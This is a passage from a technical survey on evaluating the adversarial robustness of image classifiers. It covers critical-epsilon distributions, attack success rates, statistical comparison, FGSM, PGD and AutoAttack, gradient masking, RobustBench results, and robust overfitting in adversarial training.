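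If an attack succeeds at some distance from an input, any ball around that input with at least that radius is certain to contain a mislabelled input, but most inputs in the ball may still be classified correctly. Wang and colleagues therefore state the upper bound too strongly when they say that every perturbation at or beyond the attack's distance changes the label.

The critical ε of each image determines the robust accuracy at every budget:

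robust accuracy at ε = share of all images that are classified correctly and have ε\* ≥ ε.

Bosman and colleagues measured these distributions for 12 fully connected MNIST networks, using the first 100 training and first 100 test images. They considered 200 values of ε between 0.001 and 0.399. A proof at one ε also holds at every smaller value, and a counterexample remains valid at every larger value, so the search can discard part of the range after each answer. They ran two verifier queries at a time, each limited to one hour, and the search took about 12 queries and just under two hours per image. When the verifier ran out of time or memory near the critical value, they recorded the largest ε with a proof, so the recorded distribution is a lower bound on the true one.

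For 11 of the 12 networks, a statistical test did not reject a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the values follow a bell curve. The test also showed no significant difference between training and test images. Bosman and colleagues suggest that it should therefore be possible to determine a network's robustness without evaluating many images.

This evidence is too weak to support that conclusion. With at most 100 images per set, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test can detect a difference between training and test images only if their cumulative curves are at least 19 percentage points apart somewhere. The log-normal distribution also did not fit most of the adversarially trained networks.

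The method also needs more computation on harder data. For one CIFAR-10 network trained with PGD, the verifier resolved no queries on 62% of the test images. For a convolutional traffic-sign network trained with PGD, Bosman and colleagues report an average gap of 0.048 between the largest budget with a proof and the smallest with a counterexample. This gap is about 12/255, larger than the 8/255 budget used to train the network.

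### What one accuracy at one ε hides

Suppose that networks A and B classify the same ten images correctly and have these critical values, sorted from smallest to largest:

- A: 0.020, 0.022, 0.024, 0.026, 0.028, 0.030, 0.032, 0.034, 0.036, 0.038
- B: 0.004, 0.006, 0.008, 0.030, 0.045, 0.050, 0.055, 0.060, 0.070, 0.080

| Measure | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy at ε = 0.01 | 100% | 70% |
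| Robust accuracy at ε = 0.025 | 70% | 70% |
| Robust accuracy at ε = 0.04 | 0% | 60% |
| Smallest critical ε | 0.020 | 0.004 |
| Mean critical ε | 0.029 | 0.041 |

A paper would recommend A if it tested only at 0.01 and B if it tested only at 0.04, and its figures would be correct in either case. Bosman and colleagues found a reversal of this kind between two of their MNIST networks. A and B tie at 0.025, although A's three failures all lie close to the budget and B's are much nearer the original images.

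Wang and colleagues describe two metrics by Bastani and colleagues that separate such cases. Adversarial frequency is the share of images whose nearest counterexample lies within ε. Adversarial severity is the average distance from those images to their nearest counterexamples. At ε = 0.025, both networks have a frequency of 30%, but the severity is 0.022 for A and 0.006 for B. Despite the name, a lower severity is worse, because smaller changes are enough to produce a counterexample.

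B has the higher mean critical ε because a few very robust images offset three fragile ones. Average certified radius, the mean of the distances that a verifier can prove, has the same weakness. The perturbations expected in use determine whether the three fragile images matter more than the high mean, so it is better to publish the whole curve, or at least the accuracy at several budgets.

The two lists are sorted separately, so they do not show whether the networks fail on the same images. Bosman and colleagues compared the critical values image by image, using a rank correlation that is 1 if two networks order the images identically and 0 if the orders are unrelated. Fragility depends on both the image and the network, since the correlation averaged 0.55 on training images and 0.39 on test images. For one pair of networks, it was only 0.13.

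### Attack success rate and its denominator

Many papers on attacks report an attack success rate instead of accuracy under attack. Accuracy under attack covers every test image, while the success rate usually covers only images that the network classified correctly before the attack, because an attacker gains nothing by attacking an image that the network already misclassifies.

Take the network from the first section, which classified 850 of 1,000 images correctly and lost 300 of them to an attack. Its attack success rate is 300/850, or 35.3%, and its accuracy under attack is 550/1,000, or 55%. Subtracting the success rate from 100% gives 64.7%, which is not the accuracy under attack. The correct conversion is

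accuracy under attack = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate),

here 0.85 × 0.647 = 0.55.

Attack success rate and accuracy under attack can rank networks differently. Suppose a second network classifies 950 of the 1,000 images correctly and the attack succeeds on 380 of those. Its attack success rate is 40%, which looks worse than the first network's, but it still classifies 570 images correctly, so its accuracy under attack is 57%, which is better. The attack success rate suits studies that compare attacks on one network, because the clean accuracy is the same throughout. Accuracy under attack is safer for comparing networks because it also counts the errors they make without an attack.

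Authors do not always follow the usual convention. Dividing the 300 broken images by all 1,000 gives a success rate of 30%, and counting the 150 original errors as successes gives 45%. Robust accuracy also depends on which images are counted. Bosman and colleagues leave misclassified images out of their distributions, and the clean accuracy of their 12 networks ranged from 75.7% to 99.6%. With those images left out, the least accurate network can score 100% at a small ε, but its robust accuracy over all images is at most 75.7%.

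### Sampling error and paired comparison

A test set is a sample, and another sample would give a slightly different score. If a share p of N images passes, the Wilson interval gives a range for the share that would pass among all images of the same kind:

(p + z²/2N ± z √(p(1 − p)/N + z²/4N²)) / (1 + z²/N), with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence.

| Share that passes | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
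|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40.4–59.6% | 46.9–53.1% | 49.0–51.0% |
| 90% | 82.6–94.5% | 88.0–91.7% | 89.4–90.6% |
| 100% | 96.3–100% | 99.6–100% | 99.96–100% |

Halving the width of the confidence interval takes about four times as many images, which is a real constraint for verification, where one image can take hours. With 100 images, two networks at 50% and 58% cannot be distinguished statistically from their separate scores alone. The formula assumes a random sample, so it is only approximate for studies that use the first 100 or 200 images of a test set.

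Comparing two networks on the same images can give a much more precise result than testing each on its own random sample, because images that both networks pass or both fail carry no information about which is better. Suppose network A withstands an attack on 550 of 1,000 images and network B on 580. If the networks had been tested on separate random samples, the difference of 3 percentage points would have a margin of error of ±4.3 points, so B's lead could be due to chance.

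Now suppose that the samples are the same and the image-by-image results are these:

| | B withstands the attack | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A withstands the attack | 530 | 20 |
| A fails | 50 | 400 |

The networks disagree on only 70 images, and B wins 50 of them. If they were equally robust, each disagreement would be like the toss of a fair coin, and a split at least this uneven would occur less than once in 1,000 trials. This calculation is McNemar's test. With b images that only B withstands and c that only A withstands, the standard error of the difference is

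√(b + c − (b − c)²/N) / N.

For b = 50 and c = 20, the standard error is 0.83 points, so B's lead is 3 points with a margin of error of 1.6 points.

The gain depends on how often the networks fail on the same images. If B alone had withstood the attack on 250 images and A alone on 220, the totals could still be 580 and 550, but the margin of error would be 4.2 points, only slightly smaller than with separate samples. The modest correlations that Bosman and colleagues found on test images suggest that a large gain is not guaranteed. Readers can easily check the gain if authors publish the result for each image along with the totals.

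These intervals apply to one set of weights and do not cover the randomness of training, so a claim that one training method beats another needs several networks per method. On MNIST, Flinkow and colleagues report that Marabou verified classification robustness on 46.0 ± 23.2% of images for networks trained with their new logic. For DL2, the best result on either MNIST or Fashion-MNIST was 10.4 ± 21.6%. If the ± is a standard deviation over repeated training runs, as is usual, some runs did far better than others. The DL2 spread is about twice the mean, and the percentage cannot fall below zero, which suggests that most DL2 runs ended near 0% and one or two did well. Testing each network on more images would not reduce that spread.

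## Measuring robustness with attacks

Accuracy under attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy, and how tight the bound is depends on the attack, so the same network can look robust in one paper and fragile in another. Most attacks on image classifiers compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, then change the pixels in the direction that raises the loss.

### The fast gradient sign method

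Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the simplest version, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), in 2014. It takes a single step, in which every pixel moves by the whole ℓ∞ budget, up or down according to the sign of its slope:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)).

The attack then clips any pixel that has left the valid range.

Take a classifier with two inputs between 0 and 1 and two labels, A and B. The score of A minus the score of B is m(x) = 2x₁ − x₂ − 0.3, so the classifier outputs A when m is positive. The input is x = (0.6, 0.5), its true label is A, and the budget is 0.15. Here m = 0.4, which gives A a probability of 0.60 and a loss of 0.51. The gradient of the loss is

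∇ₓL = −(1 − p_A) · (2, −1) = (−0.80, 0.40).

Its signs are −1 and +1, so FGSM moves the input to (0.45, 0.65), where m = 0.90 − 0.65 − 0.3 = −0.05 and the label changes to B.

Taking the sign matters because a step along the gradient itself, scaled so that its largest change is 0.15, would move the second input by only 0.075. That step would end at m = 0.025, and the label would still be A.

No attack can do better than FGSM on this classifier. A change of at most ε per input lowers m by at most 3ε, so the critical ε is 0.4/3, or about 0.133. In a deep network, the slopes change as the input changes, so one large step can pass over a counterexample or follow a direction that soon stops helping.

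### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) recomputes the gradient after each of many small steps. Madry and colleagues made it the standard attack in 2017. For an ℓ∞ budget it works like this:

1. Pick a random starting point in the ε-ball.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move every pixel by the step size α in the direction of its sign.
4. Project the result back into the ball by clipping each pixel to within ε of its original value and to the valid range.
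5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.
6. Restart from a new random point if the protocol asks for it. An image counts as broken if any run finds a wrong label.

In the example, the ball runs from 0.45 to 0.75 for the first input and from 0.35 to 0.65 for the second. Suppose the random start is (0.50, 0.62) and α is 0.06. The step leads to (0.44, 0.68), outside the ball in both inputs, and the projection moves the point to (0.45, 0.65), the corner that FGSM found. For an ℓ2 budget, the step follows the gradient itself, scaled to length α, and the projection shortens the perturbation to length ε if it is longer.

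Random starts help because the loss usually has many local peaks, and a single run climbs only one of them. The step size and the number of steps have to be chosen together, because the ball is 2ε wide and a run whose steps add up to less than that may be unable to cross it. *Fluently Lying* (2026), a study of detectors that locate objects in images, used 10 steps of ε/4, or 2.5ε in total, and checked the results with up to 100 steps. Instead of raising the usual loss, its attack lowers the sum of the confidences of all detections, because a detector doesn't assign one label to the whole image.

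Authors choose very different attack settings. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) reports accuracy under PGD with 10 steps, with 20 steps, and with 50 steps and 10 restarts. The last needs 500 gradient computations per image, compared with 10 for the first.

The table shows how much the choice matters. The figures come from *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) and describe wide residual networks with a 2023 defence called FSR. The C&W attack uses a loss by Carlini and Wagner, based on the gap between the true label's score and the highest score among the wrong labels.

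| Attack | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 (%) | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.92 | 59.13 |
| FGSM | 62.86 | 32.70 |
| PGD, 20 steps | 54.24 | 29.40 |
| PGD, 100 steps | 51.97 | 28.87 |
| C&W, 30 steps | 52.98 | 27.43 |
| All of the above, combined image by image | 51.10 | 26.89 |
| AutoAttack | 50.08 | 26.22 |

FGSM alone would overstate the robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by at least 12.8 points. On CIFAR-100, 30 steps with the C&W loss broke more images than 100 steps of PGD, so the loss can matter more than the number of steps. Accuracy in the combined row is lower than under any single attack because the attacks fail on different images. Reporting only the lowest single-attack accuracy on CIFAR-10 would give 51.97%, instead of the 51.10% found by combining the same runs image by image.

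### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein published AutoAttack in 2020 to remove the settings that authors most often get wrong. The user chooses only the norm and the budget. The program then runs four attacks in a fixed order, each only on the images that the earlier attacks failed to break.

- *APGD-CE* is PGD with the cross-entropy loss and an automatic step size. It starts with steps of 2ε and carries over part of each move into the next. At fixed checkpoints it halves the step if the loss has stopped rising steadily, and returns to the best point so far. This removes the need to tune α.
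- *APGD-DLR* runs the same search with another loss, the difference of logits ratio: −(f_y − max_{j≠y} f_j) / (f₍₁₎ − f₍₃₎), where f₍₁₎ and f₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying every score by a constant leaves this loss unchanged, so a network cannot defeat it merely by having very large scores. The standard version uses a targeted form and tries nine wrong labels in turn.
- *FAB* (fast adaptive boundary) looks for the nearest mislabelled point instead of the highest loss. At each step it treats the boundary between two labels as flat and moves towards it while staying close to the original image. It can find nearby counterexamples that an attack climbing the loss has passed by.
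- *Square Attack* uses no gradients. It changes a random square patch of the image by the full budget, keeps the change if it reduces the lead of the true label, and tries again, up to 5,000 times. It is there for networks whose gradients are useless.

*RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, includes a small demonstration with 50 CIFAR-10 images and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The network classified 46 of the images correctly before any attack, and its accuracy on the 50 fell to 58% under an ordinary PGD attack. APGD-CE caused errors on 19 of the 46, which lowered accuracy to 54%, and APGD-DLR caused one more, which lowered it to 52%. On the whole test set, the same network has an accuracy of 59.53% under the full AutoAttack. This figure is higher, even though the attack is stronger, only because 50 images are a poor sample, with a margin of error of about 14 points.

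### Gradient masking and how to detect it

Gradient masking occurs when an attack fails because the gradients are misleading, so a weak network looks robust. Multiplying both scores of the two-input classifier by 1,000 is enough to cause it. Every input keeps its label, and the nearest counterexample is still 0.133 away. But m is now 400, so 1 − p_A is about 10⁻¹⁷⁴, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient is then also zero, so FGSM returns the original input and the classifier counts as robust on it. An attack on m itself would succeed immediately.

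Athalye and colleagues described several reasons why a defence's gradients can fail to guide an attack. Some defences contain operations without a useful gradient, such as rounding. Some are random, so the gradient from one run doesn't apply to the next. In others, the gradient vanishes or explodes over a long computation.

Three checks can reveal masking, and each tests a relation that any competent attack has to satisfy:

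- *More steps must not help the defender.* An attack that keeps its best point can only break more images as it continues. If accuracy goes up with more steps, or if FGSM beats PGD, the attack is faulty or the gradients mislead it.
- *A large budget must drive accuracy to zero.* With ε = 1 on a 0-to-1 pixel scale, the ball contains every possible image, and an attacker can replace a dog with a ship. Robust accuracy is then zero for any classifier that uses at least two labels. If an attack leaves 20% of images unbroken at that budget, there is no reason to trust it at 8/255.
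- *Gradient-free attacks must not beat gradient attacks.* A white-box attacker has the gradient and everything that a black-box attacker has. If Square Attack, random sampling or counterexamples copied from another network break images that PGD cannot, the gradients are hiding something.

Passing a check proves little, although failing one is strong evidence of a problem. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) describes two cases that are easy to miss. Li and colleagues found masking in TRADES, a widely used form of adversarial training, but only with certain batch sizes, learning rates and loss weights. Guo and colleagues studied losses in which the gradient of one term outweighs that of the other and pulls the search in a poor direction. Their attack, designed for this problem, outperformed AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended networks.

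Talluri's program, Auto-ART, tries to catch masking before it spends time on expensive attacks. It uses the first-order stationarity condition, which for an ℓ∞ budget is

c(x′) = ε‖g‖₁ − ⟨x′ − x, g⟩,

where g is the gradient at x′. The value is zero if every pixel with a slope has already moved as far as the budget allows in the direction that raises the loss. A large value at the end of an attack means that the attack stopped too early or that the gradient kept changing direction. But a zero gradient also gives c = 0, so this measure alone would not flag the classifier with the enlarged scores. Talluri reports that the screening step identified masking correctly in 92% of the configurations it flagged. That figure counts false alarms. It says nothing about how many masked networks the screen let through.

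### Defences that failed when others tested them

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from the ICLR 2018 conference that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on gradient masking. The new attacks broke six of these completely and one partially, within the threat models stated in the original papers. Accuracy fell to 0% for four of the seven, to 5% and 9% for two others, and to 55% for the last, Defense-GAN. Adversarial training by Madry and colleagues, one of the two defences without masking, kept 47% accuracy. AutoAttack later reduced this only to 44.04%, according to the public leaderboard RobustBench.

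These were adaptive attacks, meaning that Athalye and colleagues designed each one for a particular defence. They relied heavily on two techniques that evaluators still use. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) runs the defence unchanged, but to compute the gradient it replaces any operation that lacks a useful gradient with a smooth one that behaves similarly. Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages the gradient over many runs of a randomised defence.

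Carlini and colleagues turned such lessons into a checklist in 2019, which asked authors to attack their own defences adaptively. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke all thirteen defences they examined from leading conferences, even though their authors had attempted adaptive evaluations. One of these defences, k-winners-take-all, keeps only the k largest signals in each layer and sets the rest to zero. Tiny input changes switch signals on and off, so the slope of the loss at one point is a poor guide to the loss a short distance away. An adaptive attack reduced one such network's accuracy to 0.16% on CIFAR-10.

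Croce and Hein's results from the same year suggest that many figures were inflated simply because researchers had run standard attacks with poor settings. They ran AutoAttack on more than 50 defended networks without adapting it to any of them. Talluri reports that it gave a lower accuracy than the original paper in every case but one, often by more than 10 points.

### Randomised and purification defences

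A randomised defence may add noise to an image or resize it by a random amount before classifying it, so the same image can receive different labels on different runs. If the defence labels an altered image correctly on half of its runs, a test with one run per image would give it a score of about 50% on such images. An attacker who can submit the image ten times has a 99.9% chance of causing at least one error. If the defence takes a majority vote over many runs, the result may be different again. The threat model therefore has to specify whether an image counts as correctly classified based on one run, every run the attacker can make, or a majority vote.

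The attack also has to take the randomness into account. With EOT, each step uses the average

g = (1/m) Σ_k ∇ₓL(x′, y; r_k),

where r_1, …, r_m are separate random draws. With 20 draws and 40 steps, this takes 800 gradient computations per image. If the evaluator economises on draws, noise dominates the gradient and the defence looks better.

Purification defences try to remove the perturbation before the image reaches the classifier. Two of the ICLR 2018 defences, PixelDefend and Defense-GAN, did this with generative models. A purifier usually returns an image close to its input, so BPDA can often treat it as the identity function when computing the gradient.

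Newer purification defences use diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in many small steps. The defence adds noise to the image to mask the perturbation, and the diffusion model then reconstructs a clean picture. Computing the gradient through all those steps takes a lot of memory, so earlier evaluators used approximations. Many also ran the purifier only once per image. Kassis and colleagues (2025) corrected both problems, and Talluri reports that the claimed robustness collapsed, even with a majority vote. Xiao and colleagues reached the same conclusion with separate software. Talluri proposes at least 50 random draws per evaluation. The experiments covered only images, and it is not known whether purification works any better for sound or text.

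Some randomised defences provide guarantees. Randomised smoothing has a statistical certificate that doesn't depend on any attack, and it belongs with the other methods of proof.

### The public leaderboard

RobustBench ranks networks by their accuracy under attack. Croce and colleagues admit a network only if its gradients are generally nonzero, it gives the same output for the same input, and it doesn't run an optimisation loop to classify an image. They argue that, except for defences with a proof of robustness, those that break these rules mostly make gradient attacks harder without making the network much more robust. The rules exclude diffusion purification, which is random by design.

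The main test uses the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images with an ℓ∞ perturbation budget of 8/255. The CIFAR-100 test has the same budget and number of images, while the ImageNet test uses 5,000 larger photographs and a budget of 4/255. A separate CIFAR-10 ranking uses an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Each entry has an accuracy under AutoAttack and a "best known" accuracy, which is lower if somebody has submitted a stronger attack. The best known accuracy determines the rank.

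In April 2026, the leader on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list was WideResNet-94-16, a very large residual network trained with 300 million additional synthetic images. Its clean accuracy was 93.68% and its robust accuracy was at most 73.71%. A network with ordinary training has 94.78% clean and 0% robust accuracy. The best entry in RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, an edition from about the end of 2020, had 65.87% robust accuracy. The CIFAR-100 leader in April 2026 had 75.22% clean and 42.66% robust accuracy. The newest entries on both lists date from 2024, so the lists are not a reliable record of the best published results.

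One low-ranked entry, a small network with certified training, has a clean accuracy of only 44.73%, but its robust accuracy on the test set is known to within 0.4 points. The proved lower bound is 32.24%, and AutoAttack gives an upper bound of 32.64%. For the leader, only an upper bound is known.

Four entries are existing networks with an added component. MeanSparse suppresses small deviations of internal signals from their average. The neural ODE block is a layer that computes its output by solving a differential equation.

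| Added component and data | Original network (%) | With component, AutoAttack (%) | With component, best known (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse on WideResNet-94-16, CIFAR-10 | 73.71 | 75.28 | 73.10 |
| MeanSparse on RaWideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 71.07 | 72.08 | 68.94 |
| MeanSparse on WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-100 | 42.66 | 44.78 | 42.25 |
| Neural ODE block on WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 66.56 | 71.28 | 64.20 |

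In every row, AutoAttack alone showed an improvement, but a better attack reduced the result to below that of the original network. For MeanSparse, the better attack was APGD with BPDA. For the neural ODE block, adding counterexamples that APGD had found on the original network was enough. These lower results remove the evidence that the components help, but they don't prove that the components do harm, because all of the figures are upper bounds.

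AutoAttack's results can carry a warning that they may be unreliable. RobustBench shows this warning for the neural ODE network and for a k-winners-take-all network, whose accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40% after 30 restarts of Square Attack and one restart of APGD-CE. RobustBench shows no warning for MeanSparse, so results without a warning may also be unreliable.

AutoAttack has been much more reliable on single networks without such components. Where people have tried further attacks on these networks, the attacks lowered the AutoAttack result by at most 0.13 points. For many other entries, nobody has submitted a stronger attack, so the best known result is still the one from AutoAttack.

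### The effect of a shortened protocol

Running AutoAttack on the largest networks takes a lot of computation, so researchers with little computing power run a reduced version. Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, used a quarter of the CIFAR test images and 40 steps instead of 100, and left out FAB because it had little effect on these networks. Wang reports that the accuracies are about 0.5% higher than those on the leaderboard.

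The published figures only partly agree with this estimate. Three of the four unmodified CIFAR-10 networks score 0.4 to 0.6 points above their leaderboard results, and the fourth matches. On CIFAR-100, one of three networks matches and the other two score 0.4 and 0.6 points lower. A weaker attack cannot lower the accuracy on the same images, so the lower scores probably come from the choice of images. All three CIFAR-100 networks also have a clean accuracy, which no attack affects, 0.8 to 1.6 points lower in Wang's table than on the leaderboard, so the 2,500 images were probably harder than average. Sampling a quarter of the test set gives a margin of error of about 1.6 points, three times the supposed effect of the weaker attack.

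Wang argues that this doesn't affect comparisons within the paper, because every network faced the same settings. This is true for the choice of images but doubtful for the number of steps. The paper proposes a new final layer that compares an image with a typical example of each class. These examples depend partly on the labels that the original classifier assigns to the current batch of images, so a tiny change in one image can change them abruptly. Wang acknowledges that the layer masks gradients, and therefore attacks two smoother stand-ins, the original classifier and a softened version of the new layer, before running Square Attack on the real one. Attacks on a network with this layer may well need more steps than attacks on an ordinary one, in which case cutting the number to 40 favours the new layer.

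The reported gains range from 1.6 to 5.6 points on CIFAR-10 and from 0.4 to 1.8 on CIFAR-100. The smallest gains could disappear under the full protocol. The best CIFAR-10 network reached 76.4%, but this is not directly comparable to the leaderboard's 73.71% because it was measured on different images with a weaker attack.

### Different programs for the same attack

The tests in two papers may differ even if both papers name the same attack and settings. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) summarises results from AttackBench, a benchmark that ranks attacks instead of networks. It ran 102 attacks on nine networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Each attack had the same query budget, which counted both network runs and gradient computations. The benchmark also kept the best perturbation found at any point, whereas many libraries return the last one.

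For each network, AttackBench plots accuracy against ε under every attack, then draws a combined curve showing the lowest accuracy any attack reached at each ε. The smaller the area between an attack's curve and the combined curve, the higher the attack's *optimality*, which is 100% when the two curves coincide. APGD's optimality on CIFAR-10 was 90.9% in the AdvLib library and 26% in IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. Cinà and colleagues say that such gaps often come from small details, such as the number of restarts or the choice of loss. Some other implementations crashed or mixed up the label numbers.

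The combined curve contains only the attacks that the benchmark tried, so an attack with an optimality near 100% is close to the best known result, but the true robust accuracy may still be lower. Like any attack result, the curve is an upper bound on robust accuracy, although Cinà and colleagues call it a lower bound on robustness.

A paper should therefore name the library and version as well as the attack. Anyone unsure about an implementation can test it by attacking a network from the RobustBench collection and comparing the result with the published one. An attack that leaves accuracy ten points higher than AutoAttack does on a known network will probably do the same on a new one.

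### Fixed suites and adaptive attacks

Researchers disagree about how far a fixed, public set of attacks can replace adaptive attacks, which are designed for each defence. The main argument for a fixed set is that its results are comparable, because anyone can run it and the result doesn't depend on the evaluator's ingenuity, as it does with an adaptive attack. Adaptive attacks are also often designed by the people who proposed the defence, who have little to gain if the attack succeeds. Croce and colleagues add that adaptive evaluations take a lot of time and cannot be standardised.

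A white-box attacker knows the defence and would adapt to it, so a fixed attack suite that ignores how the defence works tests a weaker attacker than the threat model assumes. If the suite is public, researchers may also try several designs and keep the one with the best AutoAttack score, which may be the one whose robustness AutoAttack overestimates most. The MeanSparse and neural ODE results are what we would expect from such selection, whether or not it was intentional.

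Croce and colleagues reply that the admission rules keep out most networks that need special treatment, and that the leaderboard accepts results from adaptive attacks. The earlier edition of RobustBench claimed that one can estimate robustness accurately "without adaptive attacks" if the rules hold, but they later softened this to "mostly without adaptive attacks". A drawback of the rules is that they leave purification and other random defences without a common ranking.

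Talluri goes further and lists the reliability of fixed suites among five claims that the literature contradicts, arguing that new attacks reverse leaderboard rankings. The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds because it comes from work on several kinds of attack at once, including a benchmark that tested 16 networks against nine attacks at 20 strengths and found worst-case accuracy below random guessing. This shows that networks robust to one kind of change can be fragile to others, but AutoAttack could still measure robustness to ℓ∞ changes of 8/255 accurately. The attack by Guo and colleagues, which outperformed AutoAttack on 16 of 20 networks, is a more direct objection.

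Auto-ART chooses among more than 50 existing attacks according to what has worked so far. This makes it a larger and more flexible suite, but it doesn't invent attacks for new defences either. Its fast score for ranking networks agrees with AutoAttack with a Kendall correlation of at least 0.81. At 0.81, the two methods rank about one pair of networks in ten in opposite orders. The fast score is therefore accurate enough for drawing up a shortlist, but not for ordering the top of a leaderboard, where neighbouring networks can be less than a point apart.

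The strongest practical objection to adaptive attacks is that they take experts a lot of time to write, but this objection may weaken if language models can write them. Talluri cites a 2025 benchmark in which the best agent broke 75% of defences presented as simplified exercises but only 13% of those in their original research code. Models have become much better at programming since then, so these figures are a poor guide to what agents can do now.

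An evaluator can use both approaches and count an image as broken if either succeeds. How much effort the adaptive attack needs depends on the network's design. For a plain network with a new training method, AutoAttack has so far come within a fraction of a point of the best known result. For a network with a new component that is random, discontinuous or placed in front of the classifier, an AutoAttack score alone is weak evidence of robustness. The easiest additional test is to attack the network without the component and try the resulting counterexamples on the full version. Together with AutoAttack, this test moved the neural ODE network from fifth place on the CIFAR-10 list to sixteenth.

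## Measuring robustness during training

Adversarial training is the most common way to make a network robust. The network learns from copies of the training images that an attack has altered, instead of from the originals. Write w for the weights and L(x, y; w) for the loss. The aim is to find

min_w Σ_i max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} L(x_i + δ, y_i; w).

The inner maximum is the highest loss in the ε-ball around training image x_i. The goal of training is to find the weights that minimize the sum of these losses. Computing the inner maximum exactly is infeasible, so the training program runs a few steps of PGD on each image, treats the result as the worst case and adjusts the weights to lower the loss there. With ten PGD steps, each update takes eleven gradient computations instead of one.

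Engineers use robustness measurements during training to choose a checkpoint (a saved version of the network), a learning rate, a training budget or loss weights. Only the ranking of the options matters, so a short PGD attack on part of the data is usually enough.

The final figure should come from a different and stronger attack than the one used in training. Training lowers the loss at the points where the training attack ends up. This can happen because the network has become correct throughout the ball, or because the loss surface has changed so that the attack no longer finds the errors. The training attack succeeds less often in both cases, so its success rate cannot distinguish them. Short PGD runs can also overestimate the robustness of a network that doesn't mask its gradients. On CIFAR-10, the FSR network in the previous section was about four percentage points less accurate under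 AutoAttack than under 20 steps of PGD.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Single-step training replaces PGD with FGSM, so each update needs only two gradient computations. It can fail suddenly, with accuracy under PGD falling almost to zero, often within one or two passes through the training data, while accuracy under FGSM stays high. Wong and colleagues named this failure catastrophic overfitting in 2020.

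FGSM can miss a counterexample that PGD finds. Suppose that, in the direction FGSM chooses, the true label's lead falls from 1 at the original image to −1 halfway to the edge of the ball, then rises back to 1 at the edge. FGSM tests only the edge, so it finds no error. PGD with steps of ε/4 reaches the halfway point after two steps and finds the counterexample there. Training on FGSM images does nothing to remove it, because the loss at the edge is already low.

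The check takes little compute. After each epoch (one pass through the training data), the engineer runs PGD with about ten steps on a few hundred images and compares the resulting accuracy with the FGSM accuracy. The images can come from the training set, since the failure shows up there too. A few hundred images give only a rough estimate, but a fall from 45% to nearly zero is easy to notice. The engineer can then return to the last checkpoint before the fall.

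### Robust overfitting and the choice of checkpoint

Training with PGD usually avoids this collapse, but robustness on test images can still decline gradually. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, trained a network on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and lowered the learning rate after 100 and 150 epochs. Accuracy under a 10-step PGD attack on test images peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first reduction, then fell to 48.6%, although the loss on attacked training images kept falling. They called this robust overfitting. In ordinary training, by contrast, test accuracy usually keeps improving or levels off.

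They found the same pattern on other datasets. The table gives accuracy under PGD, converted from their error rates. The last accuracy column shows the average over the final five epochs. SVHN is a set of photographs of house numbers.

| Data and budget | Best checkpoint (%) | End of training (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 61.0 | 54.4 | 6.6 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 56.8 | 48.6 | 8.2 |
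| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 128/255 | 71.6 | 68.9 | 2.7 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 28.1 | 21.4 | 6.7 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 37.3 | 14.5 | 22.8 |

Smoother learning-rate schedules, penalties on large weights and two kinds of data augmentation did not work better than keeping an earlier checkpoint. Larger networks were more robust but also overfitted.

These drops are large enough to reverse a comparison between training methods. For example, TRADES had a published accuracy of 56.6% on CIFAR-10 under a 20-step PGD attack, which researchers regarded as a clear advance. Rice and colleagues found that this result depended on stopping early, since its accuracy was only 49.4% when they trained it to completion. Ordinary adversarial training reached 57.7% at its best checkpoint with the same architecture and attack, so the apparent advance came mostly from stopping early.

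Picking the checkpoint with the best score on the test images introduces a bias, because the highest of many noisy scores is probably too high. If 100 checkpoints all have a true accuracy under attack of 50%, and their scores have independent sampling errors, then with 1,000 test images the standard error of each score is 1.6 points and the best score will be about 4 points too high on average. With 10,000 images, it will be about 1.3 points too high. Real checkpoints of one network fail on many of the same images, so their sampling errors are correlated and the bias is smaller.

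Rice and colleagues measured the bias from choosing a checkpoint on the test set. They trained an 18-layer residual network and set aside 1,000 training images as a validation set. The checkpoint that did best on those images had 53.1% accuracy under attack on the test set, compared with 53.3% for the checkpoint that did best on the test set itself. A bias of 0.2 points hardly matters, but it may be larger when results fluctuate more. In another experiment, they added 500,000 images labelled by an ordinary classifier instead of by people. Accuracy under attack then averaged 52.9% over the last five epochs, with a spread of 4.3 points, and the best checkpoint reached 59.8%. That peak may be partly luck, because they chose the checkpoint on the test set.

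### What has to be equal in a comparison

A comparison shows that one training method is better than another only if the other influences on the result are equal. These are the architecture, the training data, the amount of computation, the learning-rate schedule, any averaging of weights, the effort spent on tuning and the number of random seeds. (A seed fixes the starting weights and the order of the images.)

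The results of Rice and colleagues indicate how large some of these effects are on CIFAR-10. Choosing the best checkpoint instead of the last one gained 8.2 points. When best checkpoints were compared, a wide residual network gained 3.5 points over the 18-layer network, and the 500,000 additional images gained 6.5. A two-point gain attributed to a new loss function is therefore unconvincing if the experiment also used a larger network or more data.

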